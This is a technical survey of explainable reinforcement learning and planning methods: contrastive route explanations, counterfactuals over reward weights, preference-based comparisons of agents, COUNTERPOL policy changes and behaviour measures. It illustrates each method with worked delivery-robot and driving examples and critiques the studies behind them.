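Letting the user set the limit would help, and Sukkerd and colleagues mention this possibility. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* turns the question "why A rather than B?" into a constraint, and the user compares the resulting plan with the original. Garlan describes a similar process in which the user adds or changes constraints over several rounds.

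Steinmetz and colleagues instead calculate which combinations of the user's wishes no single plan can satisfy. In their example, an aircraft flies to an airport in wind that may push it off course, and the user wants to avoid both a thunderstorm and busy airspace. The policy with the best chance of avoiding the storm, about 0.78, has only a 0.168 chance of avoiding the busy airspace. Another policy has a 0.752 chance of avoiding the storm and a 0.36 chance of avoiding the busy airspace. The calculation shows whether any plan could meet the user's demands, which a short list of alternatives cannot do.

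### Judging the plan by different priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online who had passed a test of the task. Each participant received priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time, with other prices for collisions and intrusiveness. They then saw the robot's planned route on a map, judged whether it was the best available option at those prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

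Each participant judged three plans, drawn from 48 combinations of prices and maps. In half of these, the robot's plan was the best for the participant's prices. In the other half, the planner had used different priorities, and a better plan existed. Participants also had to calculate the total cost of each plan and solve one easy problem, and the researchers excluded 7 people based on these tasks.

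The 49 people in the control group saw the route with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three rejected alternatives, with an explanation of what each would improve and worsen.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. The coefficients in its statistical model imply roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

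| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan is best for the user | 68% | 89% |
| Another plan is better for the user | 44% | 75% |

People who received no explanation did worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. Garlan reports that this control group tended to agree with the robot. Their confidence averaged about 2.8 out of 4 whether the robot's plan was right or wrong for them.

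Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74). A score from −4 to +4 combined the two measures, rewarding confidence in correct answers and penalising it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points, so the extra confidence accompanied better judgement.

Most of the earlier studies didn't test whether people could tell if an agent's behaviour suited them. Amitai and colleagues, for example, asked which of two parts of the reward an agent preferred, and a person could answer that perfectly without knowing whether the behaviour suited them. Someone who knows that the delivery robot treats a slip as equal to 10 steps, and who thinks it is as bad as 50, knows that their priorities differ. But they can't tell whether the robot should have gone another way until they learn that a dry route exists and takes 4 more steps. If it took 10 more, the ice would be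 the better choice for both of them.

Sukkerd and colleagues use the task as an indirect measure of how well people understand the planner's reasoning. It is weaker evidence of that understanding, because participants could answer correctly using only their own prices and the consequences of the available plans, without knowing anything about the robot's weights. This makes the task more relevant to a user with a different reward in mind, because it tests the judgement that user has to make.

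However, the explanations also gave participants alternative plans that the control group had to find on the map for themselves, so the study does not show whether the robot's reason for rejecting those plans added anything to a plain list of them. Participants also had exact prices, while few real users could put a price on a collision.

### When the agent has to learn

A learned agent usually has no list of transition probabilities, so an engineer can't solve for the best plan under a limit and has to train each alternative instead, for example by changing the reward weights. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this work by training one network that generates a separate policy for each set of priorities.

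Training supports weaker claims than planning does. If the planner finds no faster plan, none exists in its model, whereas a longer training run or a better algorithm might still find a faster alternative that the first run missed. Training could also produce an alternative that is better on every objective, in which case there was no trade-off to explain.

Retraining can change behaviour in ways largely unrelated to the user's priorities. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn that small changes in the weights can lead to very different behaviour. They trained 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot and looked for pairs with similar scores but different movements. In one pair, one policy threw the robot's body forward with large movements, while the other kept it more upright and moved smoothly. A user who saw only the scores would miss this difference,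 whereas Sukkerd and colleagues' users saw each route on a map. An engineer could retrain with the original weights to see how much the behaviour changes from training alone.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) trains extra policies to find out which behaviours produce a learned agent's trade-off. It records the agent's runs, cuts them into short segments and groups similar ones. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies, each with one group left out. If a copy trained without a running robot's long leaps uses less energy but runs more slowly, the leaps contribute to the trade-off between energy and speed. If every score falls, the copy may simply have had worse training data. Comparing the copies helps a user see how the agent achieves its balance, but the copies are not the best policies for someone with other priorities.

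Another option is to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that success depends on whether the model captures what matters for the decision. Suppose the delivery robot has rarely taken the dry route and never encountered the wet leaves there, which cause 0.05 slips per trip. Its model would predict no slips, and the explanation would state twice the real improvement. Searching for the best alternative makes such errors more likely to matter, because the search favours plans whose value the model overestimates.

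Questions about a particular trip need even more care. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two simulated futures can each look plausible, but comparing them can still be misleading if hidden conditions differ. If the ice is wetter in one route's simulation than in the other's, the difference in slips is partly due to the weather. A planner that is given its model can also be wrong, because the collision probabilities someone supplied may be inaccurate.

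### Priorities that no weights can express

Fixed weights imply a constant exchange rate between costs. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a method of ranking policies by several rewards only if that method corresponds to ranking them by a weighted sum of those rewards. With few exceptions, this rules out strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using time only to break ties. It also rules out ranking policies by their worst score or by how many targets they meet.

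*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. Two have only one mineral each, and the third has both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and a planner maximizes a weighted sum of the two minerals, with weights that add up to 1. The better of the first two places is always worth at least 5 and the third is worth 4, so the planner would never choose the third, whatever the weights.

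Tossing a coin between the first two places gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both minerals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that weighted sums can reach all Pareto-optimal policies if randomised ones are allowed, but may miss some deterministic ones. With a coin toss, though, an owner who sends the equipment only once would still leave one group of clients with nothing.

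Sukkerd and colleagues' search for alternatives can find the third place because it sets a limit on the second mineral. If the planner has chosen the first place and must then find a plan with at least a little of the second mineral, the third place gives the most of the first mineral. The explanation can therefore show the owner a plan that the planner would not choose under any weights. There is no objective counterfactual such as "the planner would have chosen this if the second mineral had counted for more", because raising that weight would make the planner switch to the second place. To get the plan they prefer, the owner would have to add a limit or choose the plan directly.

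The expected values in the explanations can also leave out information a cautious user needs. An average of 0.4 collisions could mean a 40% chance of one collision or a 4% chance of ten. Both cases contribute the same amount to the weighted sum, and an explanation that gives only the average doesn't distinguish them. A user who worries mainly about a disastrous trip would need to see the probabilities, which a planner with a correct model could calculate.

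## Driving agents trained on different reward weights

A user who has seen the plan an agent rejected may want to know what would have made the agent choose it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, ask the general form of this question about an agent that took action a while preferring one objective: "for what alternative objective preference O' would agent have chosen action a'?" An agent's preference here is the set of weights in its reward. For the delivery robot at its first fork, a' is the step onto dry ground, and the answer is any penalty above 40 points per slip.

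The paper's example is a self-driving car that does not slow down in a critical situation and hits the vehicle in front. From an objective counterfactual, the passenger would learn that the car would have slowed down if safety had counted for more than speed. According to the paper, such statements should also help developers, because good weights are hard to choose.

### Changing the situation or the priorities

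Gajcin and Dusparic list five things that a counterfactual could change: the features of the state, the agent's current goal, its objectives, outside events, and social expectations such as laws. Each change could lead to a different action, plan or policy, which gives 15 types of explanation. The existing methods they found cover only one of these, changing the state until the agent takes a different action.

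*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates such states as pictures. The method sorts game screens by the action the agent takes in them, then trains an image generator to turn a screen from one group into a similar screen from another. In the paper's example, Pacman does not take the fastest path to a pill. In the altered picture, a ghost is missing and the agent takes that path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

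A picture like this shows what the agent reacts to, but not how much weight each factor has. If someone shortened the dry route to 4 steps, the delivery robot would take it. The user would learn that distance affects the robot's choice, but not that its reward counts one slip the same as ten steps.

Huber and colleagues tested what people can learn from the altered pictures, using three Pacman agents. One earned the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth most, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned a point for each step it survived. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent. On average, they were right about 1.65 of the three agents with the altered pictures and 0.8 without them. They also had to choose an agent to score more points or to survive longer, but the pictures made no significant difference on this task. The researchers explain that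 this choice requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, although hunting blue ghosts can earn more.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) found the same gap with a method that searches for states the agent could reach within a few actions. One of its two grid world agents takes detours to avoid the penalty for chopping down walls, and the other chops through them to finish sooner. Participants who saw the explanations predicted 76% of the agents' actions correctly. But when they had to pick the agent that suited someone who wanted low penalties, or someone who wanted speed, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

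A user with a different reward in mind faces this second kind of task, so state-based counterfactuals have not yet helped that user much. These counterfactuals have been better at exposing faults. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which people had to identify a flawed agent in Space Invaders, and Huber and colleagues report that the explanations helped. But the flawed agent could not see one of the objects in the game, which makes it a worse choice for almost everyone, whatever their priorities.

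Newer tools still change only the agent's situation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library with four methods that alter the state or the actions leading to it. The researchers tried it on a simulated agent that moves bicycles between hire stations. The agent loses 100 points for each missing bicycle and 0.01 for each bicycle it moves. A resident who dislikes the traffic from these transfers could learn which stock levels at the stations would have changed the agent's decision, but not how much larger the penalty for moving bicycles would have to be to change it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) deals with rewards, but it uses altered runs to explain a reward function instead of a policy.

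### Finding the weights that change the choice

If all the alternatives are known, an engineer can find the weights by solving inequalities. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) connects this kind of counterfactual with inverse optimisation. Classical inverse optimisation finds an objective that makes a given solution the best, so the foil has to beat every alternative, including those the user did not mention.

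Suppose the map again includes a partly icy route with 5 steps and 0.05 expected slips. With a penalty of p per slip, the costs to the robot are:

- ice: 4 + 0.1p
- partly icy: 5 + 0.05p
- dry: 8

The robot takes the icy route if the penalty p is below 20, the partly icy route if p is between 20 and 60, and the dry route if p is above 60. The threshold of 40 that was correct for two routes is therefore wrong for three. At a penalty of 50, the robot would take the partly icy route and still risk slipping.

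Counterfactuals should also change as little as possible, but it is unclear how to measure the size of a change to a reward. With two routes, the robot switches if the slip penalty rises from 10 to 40 or if the step penalty falls from 1 to 0.25. The first change is 30 points and the second is 0.75, so a program that minimised the change in points would give an explanation about time to a user who had asked about slips. In relative terms, both changes are fourfold, and both mean that a slip has to count for more than 40 steps. Gajcin and Dusparic's 2022 paper leaves the choice of measure open and suggests research on comparing reward functions as a starting point.

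It also matters when the priorities change. In the car example, safety comes first "in the critical state". A car that had put safety first for the whole trip might never have come so close to the vehicle in front. These are different counterfactuals, and a passenger who wants to know how to prevent the next accident probably needs the second.

A planner can calculate what an agent with other weights would do, but a learned agent usually has to be retrained. Recordings of the existing agent help little, since it rarely behaves as if it had other priorities. Some agents for tasks with several objectives take the weights as an input. Rajapakse and colleagues give the example of a list such as (0.75, 0.25), which makes the agent favour the first objective over the second in that ratio. An engineer can change the list and watch how the agent behaves, but how well this works depends on how well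 the agent was trained for those weights.

### Merging behind or in front

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained agents to drive simulated cars with different reward weights and compared their behaviour in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each car starts in the middle of three lanes and has to merge into the right-hand lane, where another car drives straight ahead at a constant speed. At each step the agent can speed up or slow down by 10%, turn the steering wheel 3 degrees either way, or change nothing. It gains 1,000 points for merging and loses 1,000 for crashing and 10 for leaving the road.

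The reward also has five weighted terms, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 5 |
| Closeness to the other car | 10 |
| Change from the initial speed | 20 |
| Change from the initial heading | 50 |
| Progress along the road | p |

The printed formula adds all five terms. That would reward the car for staying away from its target lane, so the first four terms are presumably penalties.

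The agents differ only in p. With p = 0, the car slows down and merges behind the other car. Gajcin and colleagues call this agent safety-oriented, but its penalty for being close to the other car is the same as the other agents'. The difference is that it gains nothing by hurrying.

The agent with p = 1 also merged behind and drove more slowly on average than its initial speed, while the agents with p = 2, 3 and 4 merged in front. These results support an objective counterfactual that the paper does not state: the car would have merged in front if the weight on progress had been 2, with the threshold somewhere between 1 and 2. More training runs at each weight would show how much that threshold varies by chance.

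The researchers report where the cars merged and how fast they drove. They don't report how close they came to the other car or how often they crashed, which is the most important number for a user who asks about crashes. Merging behind the other car sounds safer, and re-scoring both policies with −1 per crash would show whether it was.

### Separating preference from ability

Two agents can behave differently because they have different rewards or because one is worse at the task. Gajcin and colleagues want to explain only the first kind of difference. They collect cases where the agents disagree, using a procedure from *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021). Agent A drives, and at every step the program checks what agent B would do. If B would act differently, the program runs each agent separately from that state for up to 10 steps and records where each ends up. A then continues its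 original drive.

A disagreement counts as preference-based if it meets three conditions:

1. Both agents are confident. A function called softmax turns each agent's Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1. The average of the two agents' largest shares must exceed 0.8.
2. Both agents give the state a similar value. The value is the agent's highest Q-value there, after rescaling its Q-values to between 0 and 1. The two values must differ by less than 0.1.
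3. Both agents give their outcomes a similar value. A's value for the state that A reached and B's value for the state that B reached must also differ by less than 0.1.

Two equally able agents should expect to do about equally well, and should actually do so, even if they strongly favour different actions. If one ends up in a state that it values much less, it is probably less able.

The researchers compared the safety-oriented agent with each of the others and with two controls trained on the same reward. One control had the same amount of training. The other had only a tenth as much and never learned a meaningful strategy. The table shows how many disagreements over 1,000 episodes counted as preference-based.

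| Weight on progress | Against the safety-oriented agent | Against an agent with the same reward | Against a barely trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 (7%) | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 (9%) | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 (34%) | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

Some kind of filter is necessary because even agents with the same reward and training disagreed roughly 2,000 times or more in most comparisons. The filter gave the right answer in every row, finding differences in preference only for the three agents that merged in front.

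The size of the counts is less informative. All three of those agents followed the same strategy, yet the share of preference-based disagreements ranged from 7% to 34%. Three of the controls also have exactly 2,000 or 3,000 disagreements in 1,000 episodes. This suggests that the cars repeated almost the same drive in each episode, so the thousands of disagreements would come from only a few different situations.

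### Where the conditions fail

The confidence condition depends on the units of the reward. At the delivery robot's fork, Q-values of 15 and 12 give the ice a share of 0.95. If an engineer divided every reward by 10, the robot would behave exactly as before, but the share would fall to 0.57. Rescaling the Q-values to between 0 and 1 first would not solve this, because the largest possible share with the car's five actions would then be 0.40, and no disagreement could reach 0.8.

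The other two conditions compare values from different rewards. Amitai and Amir warn that two agents' Q-values may not be on the same scale, so they rescale them using each agent's lowest and highest Q-value. The rescaled values fall in the same range but still measure different rewards.

Suppose two delivery robots have different penalties per slip, 10 for the first and 50 for the second, and disagree at a fork only because of this weight. The first has Q-values of 15 for the ice and 12 for dry ground, while the second has 11 and 12. Their average confidence is 0.84, which is high enough. The highest Q-value on the map is 19 for both, just before delivery, and the lowest is 12 for the first robot and 11 for the second. After rescaling, the fork is worth 0.43 to the first robot and 0.13 to the second. The method would reject this disagreement, even though it is purely a matter of preference.

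Suppose the map also has a pit worth −1,000, which neither robot goes near. The rescaled values of the fork become 0.996 and 0.993, so the method accepts the same disagreement. The merging task has a large penalty of this kind. If its Q-values range from −1,000 for a crash to 1,000 for a merge, a rescaled difference of 0.1 is 200 points.

The method can also misidentify an error as a preference. The unlucky robot that slipped on half of its training trips has a penalty of 10 per slip, and its Q-values are 11 for the ice and 12 for dry ground. The robot with a penalty of 50 has the same Q-values, and both take the dry route. A test that uses only Q-values and behaviour cannot distinguish them, although one robot has different priorities and the other's Q-value for the ice is too low. The experiment with barely trained cars does not test for this, because those cars were bad at the whole task.

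An engineer who knows both rewards and has a simulator could use the simpler test of evaluating both policies under both rewards. The robots with penalties of 10 and 50 each do better than the other under their own reward, so their preferences conflict. The unlucky robot loses 3 points under the reward it shares with the first robot, so its choice is a mistake. This test needs no thresholds or rescaling, and Gajcin and colleagues had everything needed to run it.

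Their procedure also lets only agent A lead. Amitai and Amir repeat their own with the roles reversed, because the leading agent determines which situations come up. If a cautious car always leads, for example, the comparison may contain few situations in which the car is already ahead.

### Naming coordinates instead of priorities

To produce an explanation, Gajcin and colleagues compare the states that the two agents reach after preference-based disagreements. They use a statistical test to find the features that differ significantly, and a template to turn those features into a sentence. In their example, the safety-oriented agent prefers states with smaller values for the car's position across the road (x), position along the road (y), heading (h) and speed (v), and a larger value for its steering angle (u), than the other agent does.

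A patient reader can work out that this car stays further back and drives more slowly. The sentence gives no amounts, and it omits both progress, the only priority that differs, and the other car, which a worried passenger would ask about. It includes all five of the car's own features, probably because they all follow from the decision to drop back or pull ahead. For example, a car that merges behind may have a different steering angle at that moment even if its reward doesn't favour that angle.

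The researchers name the choice of thresholds and the restriction to two agents as limitations. They did not test the explanations on people. In this experiment, the engineers had set the weights, so they could have given a better explanation without the method. They could have said that the car got no reward for progress and would have merged in front if progress had a weight of 2. Someone choosing between two finished cars with unknown rewards would need the method more, but could not use it to find out which priority differs.

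### When a contrast helps people

In the maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, contrastive decision trees never did significantly better than complete ones. Yet the policy participants had to memorise for the contrastive trees was simply to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if something was in the way. Small trees had 4 or 5 end points and large ones had 9 or 10.

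| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster with | Rated easier | Correct (complete / contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | no clear difference | complete | 86% / 80% |
| Small | Large | complete | complete | 83% / 72% |
| Large | Small | no clear difference | no clear difference | 84% / 92% |
| Large | Large | complete | no clear difference | 90% / 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Participants were faster with the complete tree or found it easier whenever it was no larger than the contrastive tree. The effort of keeping a second policy in mind may be the reason, but the experiment did not establish the cause. Forgetting does not explain the result, because 98% of participants correctly answered a question about the memorised policy halfway through.

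The result is a good reason not to use contrast merely to save space. It applies less to large policies, since every complete tree in the study had to fit on a screen. A full description of how a car steers in every situation would be far longer than "it merges behind instead of in front". The researchers expect that contrastive explanations could become preferable when complete ones are hard to understand.

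The need for a second agent also depends on the task, since a user must see both agents to choose between them but not to predict one agent's next move. Amitai and Amir tested this kind of choice with agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. Some summaries showed both agents acting from the same situation, where they disagreed. Others showed each agent separately, in the situations that mattered most to that agent. People who saw the disagreements were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent. Separate summaries can hide a difference because two agents may act alike in the most important situations and differ everywhere else.

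The stronger Frogger player is the one with the higher score, so participants did not have to match an agent to a priority. Sukkerd and colleagues' study of rejected robot routes tested that, and showing the alternatives helped people a great deal. Together, these results support contrastive explanations when the user has to choose or judge, provided they show the consequences of both options.

### Asking the user with the same kind of agents

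Agents with different weights can also help find out what the user wants. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses them to learn a person's reward from a series of choices between two robot paths. The program treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as path length and distance on grass, and keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. It draws many sets of weights from this distribution and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other. For each set, it trains a policy or calculates a path that would be best if the person had those weights. It then shows the person the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most, and updates the distribution after the person chooses.

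On some maps, very different weights lead to the same path, so the program also changes the surroundings, for example by turning a stretch of grass into gravel. At the delivery robot's fork, a user who chooses the dry route, with its 4 extra steps, probably thinks a slip is worse than 40 steps, the same threshold as in the objective counterfactual. If the program shortens the dry route to 6 steps, the threshold falls to 20. A user who takes the ice on the first map but the dry route on the second probably thinks a slip is as bad as 20 to 40 extra steps.

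Tung and colleagues tested their method with 25 people, who answered six questions for each of two tasks. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the paths | Table | Delivery |
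|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in varied surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Best current estimate of the weights | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED differed significantly from the other methods in every comparison except the one with random paths in the table task. Participants also found its questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told participants what to prefer so that there would be a correct reward to compare with. The study therefore shows that CRED can recover an assigned priority, but people unsure of their own priorities may answer less consistently.

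Tung and colleagues name computing time as the main limitation, because the program has to search for paths within every set of surroundings it considers. In both tasks with people, it could calculate the paths directly. It trained a new agent for each set of weights only in a simulated test on Lunar Lander, and this takes much more computation.

CRED learns a reward and does not explain an existing agent, but an engineer could use its result as R' to evaluate one.

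## Explaining through the smallest policy change that reaches a target

Changing an agent's reward usually means retraining it, and the new agent may differ from the old one in ways the user never asked about. Another approach keeps the existing policy, finds the smallest change to it that would produce a given result, and uses that change as the explanation. For example, the explanation might be that a walking robot would score higher if it stopped kneeling on one leg.

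Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, COUNTERPOL, in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*. An engineer chooses a target return, higher or lower than the agent's current one, and the method searches for a similar policy that reaches it.

### Distance from the original policy

COUNTERPOL looks for the new policy π' that minimises:

|V_R(π') − target| + k × D(π ‖ π')

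The first part is the gap between the new policy's return and the target. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and k sets how much that distance counts. For a single state, the KL divergence is:

D(π ‖ π') = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π'(a))

The sum runs over the actions. It is 0 if both policies give each action the same probability, and it grows as the new policy makes the agent's usual actions less likely.

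Suppose an engineer sets a target of 13.5 for the delivery robot, which always takes the ice. The ice is worth 15 and the dry route 12, so the new policy has to take each route half the time. The original policy never takes the dry route, so only the ice contributes to the sum:

D = 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

When the user asks "why not the dry route?", the foil is a policy that never takes the ice, and that policy is infinitely far away under this distance. A policy that takes the ice on 1 trip in 100 has a distance of 4.6.

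The result also depends on k. If the robot takes the ice with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, the expression to minimise is 3p − 1.5 − k × ln p. With k = 1, the minimum is at p = 0.5 and the robot reaches the target. With k = 2, the minimum is at p = 2/3 and the robot misses the target, with a return of 14.

Deshmukh and colleagues solve this problem by updating the reference policy. Their algorithm starts with a copy of the agent's policy, runs it for several episodes and averages the returns. If the average is close enough to the target, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adjusts the action probabilities to bring the return closer to the target, while the KL term pulls them back towards the reference policy. After a fixed number of these updates, the current policy becomes the new reference. If k = 2 and each round of updates ran to its minimum, the robot would go from always taking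 the ice to taking it two thirds of the time after the first round and half the time after the second.

After the first step, the KL term no longer measures the distance from the agent's original policy. Many small steps can add up to a large change, so the final policy may not be the closest one that reaches the target.

The algorithm also learns only from actions the policy sometimes takes. A robot that never takes the dry route would produce no dry trips to learn from. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they assume policies with some randomness, which not every agent has.

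They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, minimising the gap is the same as maximising the return, as in ordinary training. The expression then matches the one behind trust region methods, which are popular training algorithms that limit how far each update can move the policy. An explanation of how the agent could do as well as possible is therefore the result of training it further.

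### Results in five simulated tasks

Deshmukh and colleagues tested COUNTERPOL on five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm, swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. For the first three, they took three policies from different stages of training and gave each three targets. They repeated every combination three times. The table shows the average return of the new policies in the pole task, with the number of times the reference moved in brackets.

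| Original return | Target 50 | Target 250 | Target 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235.6 | 48.6 (278) | 245.0 (10) | 450.6 (303) |
| 368.2 | 48.2 (108) | 245.5 (1,340) | 453.5 (69) |
| 500.0 | 56.4 (833) | 246.0 (721) | 452.1 (557) |

The averages were close to the target in all 27 combinations across the three tasks. But the algorithm stops only when it gets close, so this shows that it converges, not that the policy changes were small. The paper's results table does not give the distance between the new and original policies.

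The paper also reports that nearer targets needed fewer moves, but there are clear exceptions. From a return of 368.2, reaching 250 took 1,340 moves, over twelve times as many as reaching 50, although 250 is closer. With 10 updates between moves and 10 episodes per update, this required about 134,000 episodes. Training a new agent from scratch might not take much longer.

The researchers described how the new policies behaved in the two harder tasks. The original lander had an average return of 50. It started slowly, fell quickly after covering half the distance and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, it descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it started fast, fell freely and landed outside the flags. The original walking robot kneeled on its right leg and stepped with its left. With a higher target, it walked upright and faster.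 With a lower one, it kneeled more and dragged itself along.

These comparisons show which habits reduce the agent's reward, and a developer could use them to find faults. The researchers did not test whether people learned anything from them.

### Why the target return is not enough

The target is still measured in the agent's own reward, so it doesn't specify the outcome the user asked about. Suppose the delivery robot could also take a bad route with 6 steps and 0.5 expected slips, for a return of 20 − 6 − 5 = 9. An engineer lowers the target from 15 to 13.5, hoping to see what a more cautious robot would do.

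| New policy | Return | KL divergence | Slips per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice half the time, dry route half the time | 13.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Ice three quarters of the time, bad route one quarter | 13.5 | 0.29 | 0.2 |

The smallest change uses the bad route, because a few bad trips lower the average as much as many mediocre ones. The new robot earns less reward and slips twice as often as the original, so a user who asked about slips might conclude that caution does not help.

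Setting the target under the user's reward R' avoids this. With a target of 0.05 slips per trip, the closest policy takes the ice and the dry route equally often. Deshmukh and colleagues did not try this, but COUNTERPOL already estimates returns from simulated episodes, so an engineer would only have to score those episodes with R'.

### Behaviour as the target

In March 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed replacing the target return with something more general. Users would ask about a behaviour, which they describe as a tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. In one of their examples, a music recommender plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of queries. The song is fine as a single recommendation, but playing it that often is strange and needs explaining.

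Behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL) centres on the behaviour measure, m(π), a function that turns a policy into a single number. A larger number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. To measure tailgating, an engineer could collect situations in which a car is close to the vehicle ahead and average the probability that the car does not slow down.

A measure can also express a contrast. The question "why this action rather than that one?" becomes a difference between two probabilities in the same situation:

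m(π) = π(fact | situation) − π(foil | situation)

With the ice as fact and the dry route as foil, the measure is 1 − 0 = 1 for the delivery robot and 0 for the robot that tosses a coin. Another type of measure compares the probability of one action in two situations, such as taking the ice in rain and in sunshine. With either type, the question "why this rather than that?" becomes "why is m(π) high?"

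The paper's main example is the simulated highway agent whose survival figure rose from 0.04 to 0.85 before it sped up and crashed more often. It drives in HighJax, an existing driving simulator that Rachum and colleagues rewrote so that engineers can calculate how a behaviour measure changes with the agent's parameters. The car shares four lanes with 50 other vehicles. At each step it can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. In the right-hand lane, it earns 0.1 per step at 20 metres per second and 0.5 at 30. The extra 0.4 per step makes up for the collision penalty of 1 after two and a half steps, but a collision also ends the episode, so the car loses all later rewards.

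To measure the behaviour that led to crashes, Rachum and colleagues picked six moments from training, each two steps before a collision. The fatal action was moving left in two of them, moving right in two and speeding up in two. The collision measure, m_c, is the average probability that a policy repeats the fatal action in these six situations.

### Three proposed adaptations

Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure. They did not implement any of them, so there are no explanations of the highway agent's m_c to evaluate.

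The first adaptation is of COUNTERPOL. The measure takes the place of the return:

|m(π') − target| + k × D(π ‖ π')

For example, they suggest that lowering m_c from 0.7 to 0.1 might require the car to slow down instead of speeding up when a vehicle is close ahead, with little change elsewhere. Calculating m needs no simulation, because the situations are fixed. The KL term still needs a set of states to average over, which COUNTERPOL takes from simulated episodes.

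This version could easily produce circular explanations. If the policy is a table with separate probabilities for every situation, a change outside the six chosen situations would add distance without lowering m_c, so the smallest change affects only those six. The user would then learn that the car would show less of the behaviour if it did less of what defines the behaviour. Minimising the KL divergence also spreads the freed probability over the other actions in proportion to how likely they already were. A car that usually does nothing when it isn't speeding up would mostly replace speeding up with doing nothing, rather than with braking.

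When the policy is a neural network, changing it in one situation also affects similar ones, so the new policy might show which situations the agent treats alike. COUNTERPOL's original version can be more informative in another way, because nobody knows in advance which actions must change to reach a target return.

Another adaptation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. In reinforcement learning, the players are the features the agent observes, such as the distance to the next car. An engineer works out what would happen if the agent observed only some of the features, then adds the missing ones in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it is added.

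Rachum and colleagues propose using these values to divide up m(π) instead of the agent's return. For example, the distance to the vehicle ahead might add 0.23 to m and the relative speed might subtract 0.11. Calculating the values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features. The highway agent observes 25 numbers, which gives about 34 million subsets, so an engineer would need an approximation.

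The last method adapts data attribution, which traces an agent's behaviour back to individual training experiences. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for agents that alternate between collecting experience and updating their policy. Each experience pushes the agent's parameters in some direction, and it gets a positive score for an action if moving in that direction makes the action more likely.

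Hu and colleagues applied this to a highway agent that learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential experiences were those in which slowing down went better than expected or another action went worse than expected, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential experiences came mainly from similar traffic situations. Near the end, most scores were close to zero. Replacing the single action with m_c in the same calculation could identify which experiences led to the car's dangerous habits.

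However, the scores cover only one round of training, while the highway agent's behaviour developed over millions of steps. An experience also affects what the agent does next, and therefore the data it later learns from. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the scores across rounds by estimating how the final policy would have differed without a particular experience, including the effect on later updates and data. In a lunar landing task, some experiences that looked harmful within one round improved the agent in the long run.

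Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing parts of the training data and retraining over two rounds. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.19 for one simulated robot and 0.22 for another. For a method that left out the effects of later updates, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.14. The new correlations are higher but still weak, so a list of the experiences "responsible" for a behaviour would contain many errors.

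### Whether action probabilities capture crashes

A user who asks about crashes wants to know about an outcome, while m_c measures actions in fixed situations. Rachum and colleagues chose this deliberately. A measure that depends on outcomes requires simulation, varies by chance and is harder to differentiate. The expected number of crashes per episode depends on three quantities:

Σ (how often the policy reaches a situation) × (probability of each action there) × (chance that the action causes a crash)

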